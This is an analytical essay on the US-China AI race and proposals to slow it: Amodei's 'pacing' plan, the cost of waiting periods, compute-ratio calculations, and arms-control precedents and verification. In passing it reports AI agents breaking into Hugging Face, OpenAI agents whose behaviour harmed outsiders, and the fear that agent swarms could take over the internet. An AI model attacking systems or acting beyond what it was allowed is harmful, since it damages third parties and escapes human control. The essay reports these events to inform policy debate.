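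Kreps also expects AGI to help once it exists. Its simulations could show leaders, for example, how a rival might interpret a blockade or what sanctions would do to the world economy. If both sides used similar simulations, they might misunderstand each other less often.

Kreps assumes rivals could see test results, the scale of training and other signs of progress, but a race gives them good reason to hide these things. She admits that an open country could lose out to a secretive rival. She also assumed in 2025 that full AGI was 15 to 30 years away. If it is much closer, the uncertain period will be short even if countries don't speed up.

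Knowing the balance of power does not always calm people either. In October 1961 a senior Pentagon official, Roswell Gilpatric, announced that America was far ahead in nuclear weapons. A year later America and the Soviet Union came close to war because Khrushchev had put missiles in Cuba, partly to make up for being behind. Kreps makes a good case for sharing information, but countries can do that without racing.

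### Is China racing for superintelligence?

China is competing in AI, but there is little public evidence that its government is rushing to build superintelligence. Its national programmes focus more on spreading AI through the economy. Rendall and his co-authors see neither the secrecy nor the strict technology controls of the nuclear arms race. They quote Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher, who concludes that the story of a Chinese race for superintelligence comes almost entirely from people and organisations linked to the United States. Some of these are technology companies that would benefit from fewer rules.

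Some Chinese companies do have larger ambitions. DeepSeek says it wants to build AGI, and in September 2025 Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, described a path to superintelligence. But these companies' ambitions don't amount to a national crash programme, and Chinese developers are still short of chips.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argued in 2025 that no country was yet in a full race, because governments were investing fairly little in the most advanced models, researchers still moved between countries and many developers released their models openly. The first reason is weaker now that the Pentagon has asked for $46 billion for computing infrastructure. But the US government also lets Nvidia sell powerful chips to its main rival, which a government determined to win at any cost would be unlikely to do.

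In the game, an American government that thought China was 50% likely to hold back should hold back too if racing carried a 20% risk of disaster, but race if the risk were 10%. Chinese leaders also have to judge how likely America is to hold back, and President Trump has declared "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" There is more public evidence that America is racing than that China is.

China could still have a secret programme. In 1942 a Soviet physicist, Georgy Flyorov, noticed that American and British journals had stopped publishing research on splitting uranium, and wrote to Stalin that the Allies must be building a bomb. Chinese AI researchers still publish a great deal. Some Chinese companies have begun to keep their best models private. This might be a similar warning sign, or the companies might only want to charge for them.

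## Can democracies slow down or agree limits without losing the lead?

In May 2026 Anthropic urged American policymakers not to waste the country's lead over China. Four months later its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on American companies to slow down. He still believed democracies must stay ahead, but he had come to think AI was improving too fast for its developers to keep it safe.

### Amodei's case for pacing

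In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gives two reasons for changing his mind. The first is that AI has been improving much faster since about the summer, mainly because developers use it to build the next generation. The second is the break-in at Hugging Face, which alarmed him. He fears that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm of agents with similar faults could take over the whole internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

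He saw little point in slowing down in 2023, when people first proposed it, because the models of the time were too weak to teach safety researchers much. He compares doing safety research on those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models fail in ways that researchers can learn from, and he thinks an extra year or two would greatly reduce the danger.

His plan, which he calls pacing, would limit the speed of development without halting it. It has three steps.

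1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators desks, badges and nearly the same access as its own staff. Anthropic committed itself to this at once.
2. Companies in democracies agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Competition law may forbid such agreements, so governments would have to help.
3. Democratic governments seek limits that authoritarian governments will also accept, as far as anyone can check that they comply.

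Amodei says that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over China, because a Chinese project would overtake them if they slowed by more. He would like an extra year or two, but the measured lead is about seven months. He therefore wants to lengthen the lead while slowing down, with tighter controls on chips, distillation and theft. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he thinks a wider lead over the next three to five years would give both countries more room to negotiate limits. But Bauschard warns that a large American lead could convince Beijing that it must act soon, perhaps against Taiwan, or lose the chance.

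On 30 November, Amodei proposed legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) lists its five elements. Companies would have to assess the risks before training an advanced model or using it internally. Independent testers would examine models, and the government could block unsafe ones. Evaluators would work inside the companies. Companies might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to help build its successor. They would also have to meet safety thresholds before going further.

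Anthropic's own waiting period is only 14 days, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, though Amodei says it may grow. The company also delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, and says this helped it fix more than 18,000 security problems. Six weeks is about a fifth of the American lead over China, but the other American companies did not have to wait.

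### What would a waiting period cost?

During a waiting period, researchers can carry on with the previous model. If the new model would make them *k* times as fast as the old one, a wait of *W* days sets them back by

days lost = *W* × (1 − 1/*k*)

The Straits Times reports that METR found AI was helping Anthropic's models improve nearly twice as fast. That figure covers all the help from AI, so any one new model less than doubles the pace. A 90-day wait would therefore delay progress by fewer than 45 days. With two new models a year, the United States would lose at most three months a year, and a seven-month lead would last more than two years even if China did not slow down.

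Waiting loses more time as AI takes over more of the research. If a new model made research ten times as fast, the same wait would lose 81 days. But Amodei thinks a wait would also be most useful then, since people would have the least time to check what the AI was building.

### Slowing research and keeping the chips busy

Parrack argues that the United States can slow down without losing its lead because its real advantage is in compute. It could use less of its compute to develop new models and more to run the ones it has. Suppose that China has one unit of compute and uses half for research, while the United States has nine. The United States could match China's research with half a unit and have 8.5 left to run AI, 17 times as much as China's remaining half.

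The United States does not have one national AI project, however, and Parrack considers what would happen if China pooled its compute and America could not. If four American companies each matched China's half unit separately, they would use two units and leave seven, 14 times what China had left. America would also have more left under a less favourable estimate. The Korea Times' *AI race needs a brake pedal* (2026) gives the United States about 75% of the world's AI compute and China 15%, a ratio of five to one. At that ratio, the four companies would leave three units, six times what China had left.

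Most of those chips would be serving office workers and programmers, so the government would need a way to redirect them in a crisis. Extra copies of an AI model also help only with work that can be divided among them. They would be useful for watching thousands of networks for intruders, but less so if China had one weapon that American models could not analyse.

Parrack also suggests that going more slowly might not lose any time. OpenAI has already lost weeks or months to failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release, and it has warned more than 100 organisations about its agents' behaviour. This evidence is weaker than the figures on compute, because when one company stops to deal with an accident, its American competitors keep going. The country as a whole may lose very little time.

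### Limiting compute or delaying releases

ChinaTalk compares two ways of slowing down. The government could limit what companies put into development, such as compute or the use of AI to automate research. Or it could let them keep building but make them wait longer before selling each model.

A limit on compute shortens the lead by less than one might expect, because each further improvement takes a multiple of the compute needed for the last. Halving the compute shortens the lead by about 3.25 months, according to the rule derived earlier from the Institute for Progress's estimates. The table applies that rule to a starting compute advantage of 16 to 1 and assumes that China gains 6.5 months by copying.

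| Compute American companies still use for development | American lead if copying continues | American lead if copying stops |
|---|---|---|
| All of it | 6.5 months | 13 months |
| Half | 3.25 months | 9.75 months |
| A quarter | None | 6.5 months |

ChinaTalk concludes that if compute were limited, the United States would lose a good part of its lead but probably not all of it. By this rule, that is right if compute is cut by half but wrong if it is cut by three-quarters, unless American companies also stop Chinese companies from copying their models. The figures near the bottom of the second column are probably too pessimistic, since Chinese companies would gain less from copying models hardly better than their own.

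Delaying releases works differently, because it also denies Chinese companies new models to learn from. In ChinaTalk's example, copying and similar shortcuts save China six months, and American companies hold their models back for six months. Suppose an American company finishes a model in January 2027, and a Chinese company would normally match it seven months after its release. With the delay, the American model goes on sale in July.

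| | Chinese equal appears | Lead counted from the American release | Lead counted from when the model was finished |
|---|---|---|---|
| No delay | August 2027 | 7 months | 7 months |
| Delay does not slow China | August 2027 | 1 month | 7 months |
| Delay costs China three months | November 2027 | 4 months | 10 months |
| Delay costs China six months | February 2028 | 7 months | 13 months |

If Chinese companies depend on American models as heavily as ChinaTalk believes, the public lead stays the same and the lead inside the laboratory nearly doubles. Even if they don't depend on American models at all, the laboratory lead does not shrink. The United States would benefit from the laboratory lead only if its armed forces and network defenders could use the model before its release. Published papers, chips and spies would still help China.

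Delaying a model's release would give testers more time, but ChinaTalk does not count this as pacing, because AI's abilities would keep growing at the same speed. A delay would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face either. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* reports that the agents ran on an unreleased OpenAI research model. Anyone who fears self-improving AI more than criminals with chatbots would have to limit development itself and accept the greater drawbacks.

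### Will any lead feel large enough?

These calculations assume that a government knows how much of its lead it is willing to give up. Qian, who studies Chinese AI policy at the research organisation GovAI, doubts that American leaders will ever settle on a figure. Amodei writes that democracies should keep their lead "as large as possible", a standard that doesn't specify when they could start to give any of it up.

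Qian thinks the obstacle is mostly psychological. When tests show that China is behind, people point to some other Chinese strength and say China will soon catch up. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, for instance, but it cannot turn the extra power into AI without more advanced chips. People also mention Chinese researchers who go home from America, but of 100 Chinese-born AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still there in 2025.

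Qian is persuasive about the next year or so, the period that matters for a short slowdown. Over a decade, electricity and factories could matter much more, especially if China learns to make good chips. A government could avoid the problem Qian describes by setting the conditions for a slowdown in advance. For example, it might permit a 90-day wait as long as independent tests showed a lead of more than four months. Leaders would still be tempted to change the threshold when they reached it.

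### Is slowing down a gift to China?

President Trump opposes a slowdown because the United States is ahead and, in his view, must not lose its lead (Kumari, 2026, *AI slow down*). According to *Who gets to set AI's speed?* in The New Indian Express, he called the fear of AI a "hoax" and asked when an industry's leaders had ever sought regulation that would bankrupt them. David Sacks, who advises him on AI, argues that the leading companies can slow down without anyone's permission and that the threat of lawsuits already makes them careful.

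The figures support Trump's objection to a long halt by the United States alone. If American companies stopped completely and nothing leaked, a Chinese company working at Parrack's estimated speed would need about 13 months to make up seven months of American research. With American models to copy, it could take as little as seven months. But the figures offer little support for the idea that a 90-day wait would put China ahead. By the rule used above, doubling China's compute would shorten the American lead by 3.25 months, more than twice as much as such a wait would at current speeds. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* puts the American advantage in compute at ten to one and says it is growing. Chip sales like those Trump has allowed are one of the few things that could reverse that.

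Sacks is right that Anthropic can slow down without a law, and it has done so. But a company that waits alone may lose customers to one that doesn't. Lawsuits come after the damage. The New Indian Express also points out that OpenAI's agents harmed outsiders, whose losses no customer would take into account. The administration is open to some safeguards, though. Amodei says its White House Accord on Super Intelligence also recommended embedded evaluators.

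The American Conservative also objects that pacing would protect Anthropic and other large companies from new competitors. Anthropic does have an obvious interest in that, but its June proposals would exempt most newcomers, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. The rules would cover only developers that train very large models and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on research. However, a newcomer that tried to catch the leaders would eventually exceed those thresholds and have to meet standards that the leaders had helped to write.

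Others think Amodei asks for too little. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want to outlaw AI too powerful for people to control. An American ban would not bind China, so their plan depends even more than Amodei's on an international agreement.

### The talks on autonomous weapons

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons at the United Nations in Geneva since 2014. They meet under a 1980 treaty, the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which restricts landmines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. The negotiators' draft would ban autonomous weapons that no army could use lawfully and restrict the rest, for example by limiting where and for how long they may operate. In September 2025, 42 countries said the draft was ready for formal negotiations.

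The group works by consensus, so any member can block an agreement. Its mandate ran until a review conference in November 2026. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, had called for a binding treaty by the end of that year, but none was in force in early December. In November 2025 a committee of the General Assembly backed further work by 156 votes to 5. The United States and Russia voted against it, although the United States had supported a similar resolution in 2023.

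China says it favours a ban, but its proposal covers only weapons that meet several conditions at once, including that nobody could stop them after launch. Few commanders would want such a weapon, so the ban would leave China's drone programme almost untouched.

The countries that want a treaty could write one without the great powers, like the 1997 landmine treaty, which the United States, Russia and China never joined. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, five democracies on or near Russia's border (Finland, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland) decided to leave the landmine treaty because they did not want to give up a weapon that Russia was using freely. Democracies might also leave a ban on autonomous weapons if a hostile neighbour stayed outside it.

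### What Washington and Beijing have promised

The US and China began official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, as Bill Bishop recalls in *US-China Strategic AI Dialogue (SAID) Proposal*. That November, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. After a summit in September 2026, the White House announced a hotline for reporting AI incidents.

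Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November 2026. Thorbecke (2026) reports in *The AI arms race has a new front* that Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" without giving details. Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) reports that no written statement after the talks mentioned this agreement.

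| Date | Subject | Where the promise appears |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Human control over the use of nuclear weapons | Public statement from the two presidents' meeting |
| September 2026 | AI dialogue and incident hotline | White House announcement |
| November 2026 | AI "always under human control" | China's account of the summit |
| November 2026 | "Joint guardrails" | Remark by Trump |
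| November 2026 | Humans involved in all military decisions made with AI | Remark by Bessent |

None of these is a treaty or provides for inspections. The nuclear promise is the most specific and probably the easiest to keep, since neither president wants to let software start a nuclear war. "Under human control" could mean that an officer approves each target, or only that an officer switched the weapon on. The word "involved" in Bessent's version is just as vague, although his version sounds stricter.

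### The treaty the Soviet Union broke

Amodei would start with a narrower agreement. In September he asked the UN Security Council to support a ban on using AI to make biological weapons (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dario Amodei asks UN Security Council to back a ban*). *Negotiating AI Limits and Biological Weapons* (Lewis, 2026) dismisses such proposals as disconnected from reality. The record of the existing biological weapons treaty supports some of this scepticism.

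In November 1969 President Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons, whatever other countries did. The American programme was large and technically advanced, but the armed forces had never found much use for weapons that acted slowly and might drift back over their own troops, and nuclear weapons already deterred an attack. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who advised the government, also argued that germ weapons could become cheap, so if America perfected them it would be showing poorer countries how to threaten it. The United States had the better technology, but thought it would be safer if nobody developed it further.

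The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1972 and came into force in 1975. It bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons, but it did not set up inspections. A country that suspects another of cheating can complain to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

The Soviet Union helped to draft the treaty, signed it, and then greatly expanded its weapons programme. From 1973 it hid much of the work inside Biopreparat, an organisation that claimed to make medicines and vaccines. The whole programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people. Ken Alibek, one of its senior scientists, later wrote that he and his colleagues had assumed the Americans were lying about having stopped.

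In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American intelligence suspected the truth but could not prove it, and some respected Western scientists, including Meselson at first, found the Soviet story plausible. Western governments learned how large the programme was only after another of its scientists, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989. In 1992 Boris Yeltsin admitted that the military was responsible for the Sverdlovsk deaths.

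The Soviet Union cheated on a huge scale for well over a decade, despite the United States' good example. Yet the United States lost no war and made no important concession because of Soviet germ weapons. It could safely be wrong about Soviet compliance because its safety did not depend on having the same weapon. If Amodei is right that a lead in AI could let one country dominate another, a mistake about Chinese compliance would be much more dangerous. Fearon argues that nuclear weapons would still protect the country that is behind, in which case the mistake would be closer to that of the 1970s.

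Under a ban on AI help with biological weapons, a government could test its rival's open-weight models for dangerous advice without visiting a laboratory, an advantage the Biological Weapons Convention lacks. Washington and Beijing would also be less tempted to cheat, because neither gains when a terrorist learns to make a virus. The ban would do little about secret military models, which outsiders cannot test.

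### What inspectors could check

Successful arms control has often been limited to what each side could observe. The 1963 test ban covered nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which other countries could detect from far away. It allowed underground tests, which could be hard to tell apart from earthquakes. In 1972, the first agreement to limit American and Soviet long-range missiles capped the number of launchers, which satellites could photograph. Amodei takes those missile talks as his model for a "speed limit" on self-improving AI. The New Indian Express replies that nobody can measure a rate of self-improvement by satellite.

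Parts of an AI programme are easier to observe than others.

| What a treaty might limit | What inspectors could check | What they might miss |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced chips | Factory output, sales records, serial numbers | Smuggled chips, and chips sold before the treaty |
| Large data centres | Buildings, power lines and cooling, partly by satellite | What the computers are doing |
| Large training runs | Computer logs and power use, with access to the site | False logs, or work split among many sites |
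| Self-improvement | Very little without access to staff and code | A better algorithm |
| Autonomy in weapons | Demonstrations and records of attacks | Software that an army installs later |

Chips are the best place to start, because very few companies can make the most advanced ones. Large training runs are much easier to detect than small ones. Anthropic's June proposals would apply to models that take more than 10²⁵ calculations to train. An Nvidia H100, an AI chip introduced in 2022, performs roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ useful calculations a second during training. A thousand of them could train a model at that threshold in about 290 days, using about as much electricity as 1,000 American homes, and satellites would not detect them. A model that needed a hundred times as much computing would take 100,000 chips for the same period, and their power supply would be hard to hide.

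A treaty could therefore cover the largest projects much more reliably than small ones. That may be enough while the best AI needs enormous computing power, since a hidden project with a thousand chips could not keep up with open projects that had hundreds of thousands. But better algorithms keep reducing the computing power needed for a given ability, and anyone who stole a finished model would not need to train it.

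Inspectors inside the buildings would learn far more. Hostile powers have accepted inspectors before. Under a 1987 treaty on medium-range missiles, American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk, and Soviet inspectors lived beside a plant in Utah. They mostly checked what left the factories. Inspectors checking AI would have to look at code and training methods, which are what each side most wants to hide from the other.

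Amodei's embedded evaluators are an early test of whether this can work even within one country. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in his newsletter that companies have admitted evaluators but not given them an employee's full access, partly to protect trade secrets. The New Indian Express notes that these evaluators work by invitation and under contract, whereas a bank examiner works for the regulator. The American Conservative points out that METR gets some of its money from a foundation whose co-founder now works at Anthropic. The Toda Peace Institute would let a body with wider legitimacy than a group of democracies certify and restrict dangerous systems. China might accept such a body more readily, but the United States would have to open its laboratories to it as well.
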